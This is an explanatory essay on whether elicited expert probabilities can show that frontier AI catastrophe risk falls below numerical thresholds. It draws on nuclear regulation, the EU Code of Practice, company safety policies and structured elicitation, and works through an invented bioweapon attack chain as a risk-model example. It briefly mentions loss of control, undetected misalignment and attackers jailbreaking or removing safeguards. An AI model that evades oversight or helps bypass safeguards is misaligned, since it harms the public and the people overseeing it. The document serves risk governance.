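# Whether Expert Probability Estimates Can Show That AI Risk Is Below a Numerical Threshold

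## Background: numerical risk thresholds and why experts are asked

A risk threshold is the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given severity, usually per year. Regulators in hazardous industries have used such thresholds for decades. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung report in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). Some researchers now want similar thresholds for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. A developer would have to show that the chance of a catastrophe stays below a set number before training or releasing a model.

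To show that AI risk is below a numerical threshold, a developer needs an estimate of that risk. Koessler and colleagues list historical data, models and expert judgment as possible sources for estimates of likelihood. A probability obtained by asking people for their judgment, rather than by counting events, is called an elicited probability. For example, a developer might ask seven virologists how likely it is that a person with no laboratory training, helped by a chatbot, will grow a particular virus within a year. If their median answer is 3 percent, that figure is an elicited probability.

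Decision-makers would normally receive the estimate as part of a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as an organized argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular way and setting. The paper sketches one for a chatbot open to anyone with a free account. In the sketch, the developer claims that the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below 1 in 10 million per year. It argues that the model is not capable enough to do serious harm even if it tries. The evidence includes test results, a report from outside testers who attacked the system and, most relevant here, expert judgments about which capabilities would be dangerous.

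### Where one in ten thousand comes from

The risk threshold most often borrowed for AI is 1 in 10,000 per year. It has a British source and an American one, and it measures something different in each.

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, reporting on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on how much nuclear risk is tolerable. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), the revised version of the HSE's reply, explains the British figure. The HSE found that a risk of death of around 1 in 1,000 a year was about the most that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted; only fishermen and a few small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, ran more. It judged that the limit for a member of the public had to be at least ten times lower, and so set it at 1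 in 10,000 a year, which happened to equal the average person's risk of dying in a traffic accident. It called a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 a year, roughly the chance of electrocution at home, "broadly acceptable". Between these two levels, the operator has to keep reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

The limit is therefore the level of risk that people are judged to tolerate at work, divided by a round number. Nothing in this calculation is specific to reactors, and the Executive applied the limit to any large industrial plant. For new nuclear stations it chose a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000, partly because it judged that new stations could meet that figure and that compliance could be measured.

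The British limit of 1 in 10,000 per year concerns the chance that one particular person dies, so it does not carry over directly to an AI catastrophe, which would kill many people at once. British nuclear inspectors have a separate, tighter scale for accidents that kill many people. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from the present regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, restates the 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 figures for individuals. For accidents at a site that kill 100 people or more, it treats a risk above 1 in 100,000 per year as unacceptable, and inspectors would stop pressing for further reductions below 1 in 10 million. An AI developer held to 1 in 10,000 per year for a mass-casualty event would therefore face a limit ten times looser than the one for a single nuclear site.

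These figures are also less binding than their precision suggests. The same draft says the risk framework has "no legal status"; the legal duty is to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and inspectors use the numbers to help decide where to look. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *ONR Consultation Document* (2026), published in July, proposes renaming the regulator's "numerical targets" as "risk indicators". The regulator plans a final version by the end of the year. The values may still change, since the government told the UK Parliament in March 2026 that an independent panel would review how the nuclear sector interprets the whole tolerability framework.

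The American figure limits how often a reactor should suffer core damage, an accident that harms the fuel inside it, whether or not anyone outside gets hurt. According to Callan (1997), *Elevation of the Core Damage Frequency Objective*, a staff paper for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an advisory committee proposed 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year in 1987, and the Commission approved it in June 1990 as a "subsidiary benchmark" beneath its main safety goals. Those goals limit a plant's contribution to local deaths to 0.1 percent of the risk people already run from other causes. Callan states that the goals do not replace the Commission's regulations, and that the Commission first intended them for reviewing rules in general, not for judging individual plants. Callan thus describes a less strict standard than later writers on AI, who sometimes say that every reactor design must prove it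 meets the core damage figure.

### The numbers proposed for AI

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes one of the more detailed sets of AI thresholds, with eight examples. A regulator would name the categories of risk and set an acceptable level for each, and the developer would have to show that its activities stay below every one of those levels.

| Example threshold | Risk categories |
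|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Unprecedented concentration of power; unexpected economic shock from automation |
| 1 in 10,000 | Widespread increase in discrimination; misinformation that threatens national security or democratic institutions |
| 1 in 100,000 | Biological weapons; offensive cyber capabilities; other major threats to national security; widespread loss of human control over AI |

Wasil and colleagues offer both the categories and the numbers as illustrations, and say that regulators should have their own process for setting them. The table gives no period, so 1 in 100,000 could mean per year, per model or over all time, and a phrase like "major global security risk" does not specify how severe the harm must be. If the period is a year, their strictest figure is a hundred times looser than the 1 in 10 million in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. The two figures cover different harms,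 but such a wide gap between two illustrations from the same year suggests that people in the field have not agreed on what the number should be.

No big developer appears to have adopted such a number. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but the text let them define those thresholds by what a model can do instead of by how likely harm is. Most took that option. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes these capability thresholds as the most common kind in biosafety. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* defines its weapons thresholds by uplift, the extra help a model gives someone trying to carry out a threat scenario.

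*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the published safety policies of twelve companies and found none that stated an acceptable risk as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and xAI uses more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but neither says what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI does have numerical limits on model behavior, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). Its model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and should be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Anyone with the tests can measure these rates, but the limits don't establish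 how many deaths per year would go with a 5 percent answer rate.

Little had changed by mid-2026. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) still lists the question of which risks to accept as an open problem. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute advises Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

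The law does not set a number either. Developers of the most capable models can comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for failing to follow them. Neither sets an acceptable probability of catastrophe. Under SB 53, a company that wrote 1 in 10,000 into its framework might be held to it in court, which could be one reason for companies to leave the number out.

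### Why counting cannot do the job

The most convincing way to show that something happens less than once in 10,000 years would be to watch for long enough, and a short calculation gives the time required.

Let $p$ be the true chance of a catastrophe in any one year, and suppose that $n$ years have passed without one. If the years are independent and alike, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound on $p$ is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5 percent chance of occurring. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and solving for small $p$ gives

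$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Under the statistical rule of three, if no event occurs in n years, the 95% upper confidence bound on its annual probability is about 3/n. Lowering that bound to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 event-free years, 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000, and 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the record for modern AI covers only about four years. If we assume that those years contained no AI catastrophe and that the risk was the same in each, the exact formula gives an upper bound of about 53 percent per year. The record is therefore too short to show that the annual risk is low.

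Nuclear engineers can shorten the wait by pooling operating experience across reactors. Four hundred reactors running side by side produce 30,000 reactor-years in 75 calendar years, which is long but imaginable. Pooling works much less well for AI models. Different companies train their models on overlapping data with similar methods, and the same attackers probe them, so one newly discovered trick may defeat many models in the same week. Their failures are therefore not independent. Models also gain new abilities from year to year, so a clean record for an old model is weak evidence about a new one. And some of the harms at issue, such as a permanent loss of control, could happen only once, so no record of repeated events could build up.

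When accidents are too rare to count, engineers can also break the accident into steps, such as a pump failing and then its backup failing, count how often each step goes wrong, and combine the results. This is how the nuclear industry estimates frequencies far below anything it has observed. But some steps are also too rare to count reliably. The Health and Safety Executive had good data on operators' slips and lapses, but it considered the record too thin for a reliable estimate, specific to a plant design, of the rarer errors in which staff misunderstand the state of the plant, as they did at Three Mile Island. Its officials relied on judgment, informed by engineering knowledge, to conclude that such hard-to-quantify factors would raise the chance of a large release by less than a factor of ten. The Executive described its figures for remote risks as "unavoidably broad estimates".

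AI researchers can also break a catastrophe into steps, called a risk model, but they have less data for those steps than reactor analysts do. A reactor analyst uses judgment to fill the gaps between measured failure rates. For AI-assisted bioterrorism, there is very little data beyond test scores for what the AI model can do. Nobody has a failure rate for would-be attackers who had a chatbot's help, because there have been too few attackers of any kind. Stelling and colleagues found no company that had published probabilities for its risk models. For most steps, the only available source for those probabilities is careful guesses by people who know the subject.

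### What "demonstrate" asks for

A careful guess may be good enough for planning, but proposals like that of Wasil and colleagues require more because they put the burden of proof on the developer. In Buhl and colleagues' approach, the reviewer likewise assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe. British nuclear regulation already works this way. The Office for Nuclear Regulation says the "onus" is on the operator to build the safety case.

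The burden of proof determines what happens when the risk is unknown. Suppose the evidence fits a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 about as well as it fits 1 in 1,000,000. If a regulator had to prove danger before stopping a release, the release would go ahead, but if the developer has to prove safety against a limit of 1 in 10,000, it fails, even though no one has shown that the model is dangerous. The developer therefore has an obvious interest in producing an estimate that appears well founded.

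Someone with no stake in the answer must be able to check the evidence. The British nuclear draft calls for "verifiable evidence" and a safety case that independent reviewers can assess. Even when the estimated risk is very low, inspectors are to refrain from intervening only if the estimate is credible. To check an estimate for a pump, an inspector can ask for the maintenance log and count the failures. For an expert panel, the inspector can find out who sat on it and who paid them, read the questions and the recorded reasons, and redo the arithmetic, but cannot compare the final figure with a record of catastrophes.

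Suppose a developer faces a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year and submits an estimate of 1 in 50,000 from well-chosen experts who used a sound procedure. Has the developer shown that the risk is below the limit, or only that these experts believe it is?

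## Stating the threshold so that an estimate can meet or miss it

An estimate of 1 in 50,000 per year meets a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year only if both numbers refer to the same risk. A limit on "the chance of an AI catastrophe" leaves open how many deaths make a catastrophe, whose models count, whether to include risk that existed before AI, and whether to assume that the safeguards work. The regulator or the developer has to settle these points before asking experts for a number. Otherwise, the developer can choose an interpretation under which its estimate passes, perhaps without realizing it.

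### Which harm, and how severe

Small disasters happen more often than large ones, so a limit on their probability must specify a minimum severity. Suppose experts estimate a 1 in 50,000 yearly chance that a model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths, and suppose the chance rises tenfold each time the minimum death toll falls tenfold. The chance of an event with at least 100 deaths is then 1 in 5,000. Against a limit of 1 in 10,000, the model passes if a catastrophe means at least 1,000 deaths and fails if it means at least 100. OpenAI's and xAI's definitions of severe harm differ by at least a factor of ten.

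Some harms have no natural unit to count. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, favor limits of the form "X% chance of Y harm", where Y might be lives lost or economic damage. They think this form suits cyberattacks because security specialists already use tested methods to manage such risks, minor AI-assisted attacks will probably come before major ones, and existing reporting systems will pick up many of them. They doubt that it suits damage to the information environment or to fundamental rights, and they find the severity of a loss of human control hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much.

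One proposal is to use scenarios where numerical thresholds fail. A chosen scenario that comes fully true would mark the top tier of risk, and one that comes partly true would mark a lower tier. Where scenarios fail too, the fallback would be capability thresholds. A numerical limit on "loss of control" therefore requires someone to first write down the event that the experts should imagine. Otherwise, each expert will estimate the probability of a different event.

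### Per year, per model or per developer

Aviation regulators count risk per flight-hour, and the American nuclear regulator counts it per reactor-year. Neither unit has an obvious counterpart in AI. Suppose a developer releases four models in a year, each with a 1 in 30,000 chance of causing a catastrophe during that year. Each model meets an annual limit of 1 in 10,000 per model. Together, the four carry a risk of up to 1 in 7,500, which could exceed the same limit if it applies to all of the developer's models combined.

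A limit per developer has the same weakness. Caputo and colleagues point out that people who discuss AI risk management tend to look at one company's procedures at a time, although society accepts the risk from all the companies together. A regulator could avoid this by setting a limit for the whole of society and dividing it among developers.

Take a societal limit of 1 in 10,000 per year and five developers with equal shares. Each developer may then contribute

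$$\frac{1}{10{,}000}\times\frac{1}{5}=\frac{2}{100{,}000}$$

per year. That share has to cover every kind of catastrophe. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies monitor two to four categories of risk, drawn from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. With four categories and equal shares again, each category gets

$$\frac{2}{100{,}000}\times\frac{1}{4}=\frac{5}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

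The division works whether or not the risks are independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. Twenty shares of 5 in 1,000,000 keep the total at or below 1 in 10,000, even if a single new trick defeats every developer's safeguards on the same day. (In that case the true total is lower than the sum, so equal division is stricter than it needs to be.)

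The same expert estimate of 1 in 50,000 can put the developer within the limit or over it, depending on what the limit and the estimate cover. If the whole limit applies to this developer alone, the estimate is one-fifth of the limit. If the limit is divided among all five developers, this one's share is 2 in 100,000, which the estimate uses up exactly. If the experts also considered only biological weapons, the estimate is four times the developer's share for that category.

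| Developers sharing the limit | Share per developer | Share per developer and category |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 15 | 1 in 150,000 | 1 in 600,000 |

The table goes up to fifteen because the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules for advanced models assumed the rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In the same statement, on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warn that the EU's present cutoff, based on the computing power used in training, may soon cover hundreds of models. If 200 models shared the limit equally, each model's limit would be 1 in 2 million.

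Equal shares are simple but hard to defend. A company with a billion users gets the same allowance as a start-up. When a sixth developer enters the market, each of the other five developers' shares shrinks from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 60,000, and one of them may fall out of compliance without changing anything. Caputo and colleagues also raise the possibility that different systems interact to cause harm nobody foresaw. If an attacker needs one company's model to plan and another's to write code, each company may leave the attack out of its own estimate.

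The period matters too. If the risk stays at the societal limit for 50 years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{50}\approx 0.5\%.$$

Whether a 0.5 percent chance over 50 years is tolerable depends heavily on how severe the event is defined to be. That chance amounts to five expected deaths if the event would kill 1,000 people, and about 40 million if it would kill everyone now alive.

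Using an annual figure also assumes that risk stays fairly steady through the year, which may not be true of AI. Caputo and colleagues want regulators and companies to consider reassessing a released system when a skilled new attacker appears, when someone discovers a new jailbreak (a way around a model's refusals), or when new techniques make an old model more capable. An estimate from January may be out of date by June, so the limit should come with a list of events that cancel the estimate before the year ends.

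### Total risk or added risk

Some of the catastrophes that people fear from AI could happen without it. Suppose the chance of a biological attack with 1,000 or more deaths would be 5 in 10,000 per year in a world without chatbots, and a new model raises it to 5.2 in 10,000. The total risk exceeds a limit of 1 in 10,000, and would do so even if the developer shut down. The increase is 0.2 in 10,000, or 1 in 50,000, which is within the limit. For misuse, then, a limit on total risk can be impossible for any developer to meet, which is a good reason to apply the limit to the increase.

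It is hard to choose the baseline from which to measure an increase in risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that AI developers increasingly rely on marginal risk, the difference between the risk with a model and the risk at some baseline. The baselines vary widely: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model, or competitors' models. European transport regulators similarly require a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. This keeps transport from becoming less safe, but the state of the art in AI may itself become more dangerous each year. If a developer compares each model with the one before, and ten models in a row each add 1 in 50,000 to the yearly risk, all ten pass even though together they add 2 in 10,000, twice the limit of 1 in 10,000. Ziosi and colleagues discuss this as the "boiling frog" problem. Comparing models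 with competitors' lets risk rise in the same way across an industry, and Stelling and colleagues found several companies whose policies measure risk that way.

A fixed baseline, such as the world before the first capable chatbots, prevents the drift. But it requires experts to imagine the present without AI, which gets harder every year. This is much less of a problem for loss of control, because an AI system can't escape human control in a world without AI. With that baseline, the total risk and the increase in risk are therefore the same number.

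A developer can also report both absolute risk and the risk its own models add. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic now publishes periodic risk reports that are meant to describe absolute risk even where its models add little to what competitors' models already make possible.

### Before or after safeguards

Safety engineers distinguish inherent risk, the level before any safeguards, from residual risk, the level that remains afterwards. Suppose a model with no safeguards would carry a risk of 1 in 2,500 per year, and that its refusals, filters and account bans stop 95 percent of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. The residual risk is then 1 in 50,000, which meets the threshold of 1 in 10,000. If a new jailbreak reduces the share of attempts stopped to 70 percent, the residual risk rises to about 1 in 8,300, which misses it. At 75 percent,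 the residual risk equals the threshold. In this example, the result depends more on how well the safeguards hold up than on what the experts believe about pathogens.

Caputo and colleagues note that attackers can currently remove or bypass safeguards, and they conclude that extremely capable systems may belong in the unacceptable tier whatever safeguards the company adds. The argument is strongest for models that anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards themselves, so the risk estimate before safeguards is probably the right one to compare with the threshold. For a model that stays on the company's servers, it is reasonable to use the estimate of the risk that remains after safeguards, provided that it includes the chance that someone steals the model.

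The limit must also specify which summary of the experts' answers it applies to. If five experts give a median of 1 in 50,000 but one of them says 1 in 1,000, the mean is at least 1 in 5,000. The median would then meet any limit between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 5,000, but the mean would exceed it.

### What the EU's code requires

The most detailed official answer to these questions is in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively show that a company has complied with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a company that released a model before August 2025 has until August 2027 to make it comply.

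Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, roughly a large-scale risk from the most advanced models. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls this a major advance because companies usually just compare test results with capability thresholds. But the estimate need not be a number. The Code's examples include a score such as "moderate" or "critical", a pairing of "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros.

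To decide whether a risk is acceptable, signatories to the Code must define tiers of risk by what a model can do, and they may add risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that providers compare their risk estimates with these tiers. But if a tier begins when a model can guide a novice through every step of making a known pathogen, a probability estimate of 1 in 50,000 neither meets nor misses it. Signatories may replace tiers with other criteria only for risks that tiers don't suit and that the Code has not singled out. Biological weapons are among the risks it singles out, so a developer can add a probability limit to its capability tiers for them but can't use one instead.

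Each risk must be acceptable with a safety margin, and so must the overall risk. The margin has to allow for

- capabilities that improve after the assessment,
- tests that fail to bring out everything the model can do,
- the past accuracy of similar assessments, and
- safeguards that attackers bypass or switch off.

The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't specify its size. Past accuracy is hard to assess for expert estimates of rare catastrophes, because there is almost no record to judge them by. Overall risk is hard to determine when the individual risks are described in words. A developer can add four probabilities, but the Code has no rule for adding four risks marked "moderate".

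The Code is explicit about some of the other choices. It covers risks "stemming from the model", so the unit is the model, but its measures on estimating and accepting risk state no time period. A signatory that finds a risk unacceptable must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess it again, so the decision depends on the residual risk. Signatories must still give the AI Office a comparison between the risk with safeguards and the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full capabilities. They must also describe the conditions under which their justification would no longer hold, which is similar to the list of cancelling events suggested above.

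The Code allows more use of forecasts for questions of timing. Signatories have to estimate when they will next build a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. They may base this estimate on probability distributions, surveys and combined forecasts, as long as they explain their assumptions.

### How large a margin, and what follows from a miss

Caputo and colleagues go further than the Code on margins. They would scale the margin with the likely measurement error and require larger margins in the more dangerous tiers. If expert estimates in some field could be wrong by a factor of ten, a limit of 1 in 10,000 becomes a target of 1 in 100,000, which the estimate of 1 in 50,000 fails to meet. The rule is sensible, but it requires a figure for the error, and nobody has one for the risks that need the largest margins.

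They describe two ways for safeguards to bring a system under its limit. A company could have a risk budget and choose the cheapest safeguards that keep it within the budget, or a regulator could require particular safeguards for each tier regardless of cost. They think the second approach might be better while the science is immature. It also relies less on the estimate, because a company with a risk budget has to estimate the effect of every safeguard and saves money if its estimates are optimistic.

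*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts in autumn 2024 what should happen when an estimate misses the limit, among many other questions. Of the 379 people invited, most of them from the OECD's network of AI experts, 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Mean rating |
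|---|---|
| If a system exceeds a risk threshold, the company should examine it further before deployment | 1.49 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay within thresholds | 1.44 |
| There should be a level above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| A lack of reliable estimation methods makes risk thresholds hard to set and apply | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions | 1.22 |
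| Different harms should have different risk thresholds | 1.22 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment | 0.00 |
| There should be a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks | −0.67 |

The experts supported using risk thresholds as a reason to examine a system more closely, but as a group they neither supported nor opposed using them to determine the decision. Schuett and colleagues attribute this mainly to the unreliability of current estimates. One respondent to a parallel public consultation wrote that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". The experts' position makes sense. If missing the threshold leads only to more testing, an estimate that is somewhat too high causes a delay of a few weeks. An estimate that is too low does more damage because the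 extra testing never happens, and the experts expected companies to err in that direction.

Participants also supported the British system, which has an upper limit and a lower level below which risk is broadly acceptable (0.91). Between the two, there is a duty to keep reducing risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate (0.90). The British figures for individuals are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, so a developer with an estimate of 1 in 50,000 would meet the upper limit but still have that duty.

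Schuett and colleagues acknowledge a bias in the survey. The questionnaire didn't directly ask whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and its 98 statements about thresholds may lead respondents to assume that they are.

### What the developers publish

Companies have mostly not made these choices. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on defining a risk tolerance, the amount of risk a company is willing to accept. Meta scored highest with 22 percent, followed by OpenAI with 16 and xAI with 13, and almost all the others scored below 10. Meta got most of its credit for naming the outcomes it wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. Google DeepMind declined to attach any acceptance criteria to what it called exploratory thresholds for misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend). No company explained how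 it had arrived at its tolerance.

The scores cover written commitments, so a company with careful private estimates could still score badly. But an outside reviewer has only the written commitments, and they provide few of the numbers required for the calculation above. None of the twelve set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 percent, so a reader has no figure to replace the 95 percent in the earlier example. OpenAI does have a numerical capability threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It is met if a generation's worth of model improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace continues for several months. People with access to the company's records could check whether this has happened, but they would still need a risk model to derive a probability of harm from it.

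Anthropic, which had the highest overall score, has since rewritten its policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy paired capability levels with the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and that the company promised to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. Anthropic released a substantially different version 3.0 in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, is the fifth version in under five months. The company changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons in the same period, so anyone comparing an estimate with this policy should name the version.

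Under the new policy, the company publishes risk reports. The first assesses the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's AI systems given both their capabilities and the safeguards in place, so it covers residual risk at the developer level. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August states its main claims about misalignment in words. It describes expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed as "very unlikely". If such unnoticed misalignment does exist, the report considers the company "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it.

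These words don't settle whether the risk is below 1 in 10,000. Someone who takes "very unlikely" to mean 2 percent and "somewhat likely" to mean 60 percent gets 0.02 × (1 − 0.6), or 0.8 percent, before allowing for the chance that such a model never attempts anything catastrophic. Allowing for that would have to reduce the result by a factor of 80 to reach 1 in 10,000. Anthropic may have much smaller numbers in mind, but a reader can't tell what they are from the wording.

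Capability thresholds also leave room for disagreement. The evaluation group METR reviewed the August report's section on automated research, with access to a private version of the report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, and also thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

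## Eliciting the estimate: expert panels and risk models

Once the developer has settled the harm, the period and the baseline, it still needs a probability. It could ask a panel directly how likely the model is to help cause an attack with 1,000 or more deaths next year. Or it could build a risk model, ask the panel how likely each step leading to the attack is, and multiply the answers. Few people can tell whether they believe a chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. With a risk model, the panelists estimate larger probabilities, such as 5 or 20 percent, and the developer calculates the small one from them.

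### Questioning a panel

Either way, the developer needs a fixed procedure for questioning people, known as structured elicitation. In the best-known procedure, the Delphi method, researchers put the same questions to a group of experts in several rounds. After each round they show everyone a summary of the answers, and the experts can then revise their own. The experts usually answer anonymously, which makes it harder for a famous or forceful member to sway the others. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts. The University of Queensland (2026), some of whose staff ran the study, says that it had three anonymous rounds and reported only combined answers, and that this limited the influence of any one person's interests. A regulator checking a developer's panel would probably want the individual answers too, at least in confidence.

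SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, uses a variant of Delphi called IDEA, short for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Each expert first studies the question and makes an estimate alone. The group then discusses these estimates, each expert privately makes a second one, and the researchers combine the second estimates mathematically. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and encourage critical thinking. The experts don't have to agree.

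In the full IDEA procedure, each estimate has four parts: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies within the range. An expert who gives a range of 2 to 20 percent, a best guess of 5 percent, and a confidence of 80 percent thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the true value is outside the range. People tend to give ranges that are too narrow, and the procedure is supposed to reduce this problem by letting experts choose the range before they state their confidence in it.

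### From scenarios to a yearly figure

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes how SaferAI turns a concern such as AI-assisted hacking into a numerical risk estimate. The researchers first choose which scenarios to model. For cyberattacks, they list 560 combinations of attacker, target and attack type, then keep a small set that are plausible, have historical precedents and leave room for AI to help. They acknowledge that this favors familiar attacks over new ones that AI might make possible, but they think the bias is tolerable over the next 12 months because new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the total. However, a developer who uses such an estimate to show that risk is low is treating the risk from every omitted scenario as zero.

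Next, they split each scenario into four factors: how many attackers there are, how many attempts each makes in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. If $n$ is the number of attempts per year by all attackers together and $p$ is the chance that any one of them succeeds, the yearly probability of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^n \approx np \quad \text{for small } np,$$

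assuming that the attempts are independent. The researchers usually split $p$ further, into the steps that an attacker has to complete.

How finely to split a question is a matter of judgment. Narrow questions are easier to answer, and the answers show which step holds attackers back. But an expert asked whether a government's hackers will get into a network can draw on everything they know about such hackers, including methods that no diagram lists. If the researchers split that question into specific methods, they will miss some. Experts may also imagine different attacks when they answer the narrow questions, so the product of their answers may not correspond to any attack that could happen.

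The third stage estimates the baseline, which is the risk if attackers had no useful AI. The researchers rely on historical frequencies, incident reports and case studies, and a specialist reviews the result. In one test of this review, they gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to check, three of which they had secretly falsified along with the supporting reasons. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, in a field with many recorded attacks.

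To estimate uplift, the researchers measure what the AI can do, mostly with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for scoring AI models. They rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each one, they ask the panel how likely a criminal group with full access to the AI would be to complete a given step of the attack if that task were the hardest the AI could reliably solve. They then join the answers into a curve that maps benchmark scores to probabilities. When a new model comes out, the developer can run the benchmark and read the new probability off the curve without consulting the experts again.

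The last stage turns the answers into a distribution for the whole risk. For each probability, the researchers fit a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, to the expert's best guess and range. For quantities such as the number of attackers they use a related curve called PERT, whose mean is

$$\mu=\frac{a+4m+b}{6},$$

where $a$ is the lower end of the curve, $m$ the best guess and $b$ the upper end. With ends of 1 and 9 attackers and a best guess of 2, the mean is 3.

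A computer then combines the curves by Monte Carlo simulation. In each of many runs, it picks one expert, draws a random value for every factor from that expert's curves, and calculates the risk. Taking all the values in a run from the same expert preserves the connections between that expert's estimates. For example, someone who thinks attackers are numerous may also think they are skilled.

### Multiplying out a chain

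Here is an invented example. Each year, one group sets out to kill at least 1,000 people with a biological weapon and tries to get help from a particular developer's model, without which it would have no chance. An expert panel puts its chance of getting past the model's safeguards at 10 percent, of obtaining the materials at 10 percent, of producing a working weapon at 5 percent, and of releasing it effectively at 20 percent. If all that happens, the chance of 1,000 or more deaths is 20 percent. The yearly probability is

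$$0.10\times0.10\times0.05\times0.20\times0.20=0.00002,$$

or 1 in 50,000. No expert had to name a number below 5 percent, and the result is five times better than a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires.

The result is also sensitive to errors in the panel's estimates. If the true value of every step is twice the panel's estimate, the product is $2^5=32$ times as large, or about 1 in 1,600. Most people would consider 10 percent and 20 percent fairly similar guesses about something nobody has measured. A modeler can also lower the product by adding steps, because every factor is below one. Inserting "the group avoids arrest" at 50 percent halves the estimated risk, even if the panel had already allowed for arrests when it judged the other steps. Under SaferAI's rules, modelers should leave out steps that an attack could succeed without, and steps that repeat an earlier cause of failure. Anyone reviewing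 a developer's model should check for both kinds of step.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one assumes that the attacker has completed the earlier steps. An expert can easily answer a slightly different question by estimating how often the average attacker would manage the step. The two answers can differ if, for example, one attacker in ten is skilled and the rest are not.

| Step | Average attacker | Skilled (1 in 10) | Unskilled (9 in 10) |
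|---|---|---|---|
| Gets past the safeguards | 10% | 55% | 5% |
| Obtains the materials | 10% | 55% | 5% |
| Produces a working weapon | 5% | 32% | 2% |
| Releases it effectively | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| 1,000 or more deaths follow | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Product | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 79 | 1 in 670,000 |

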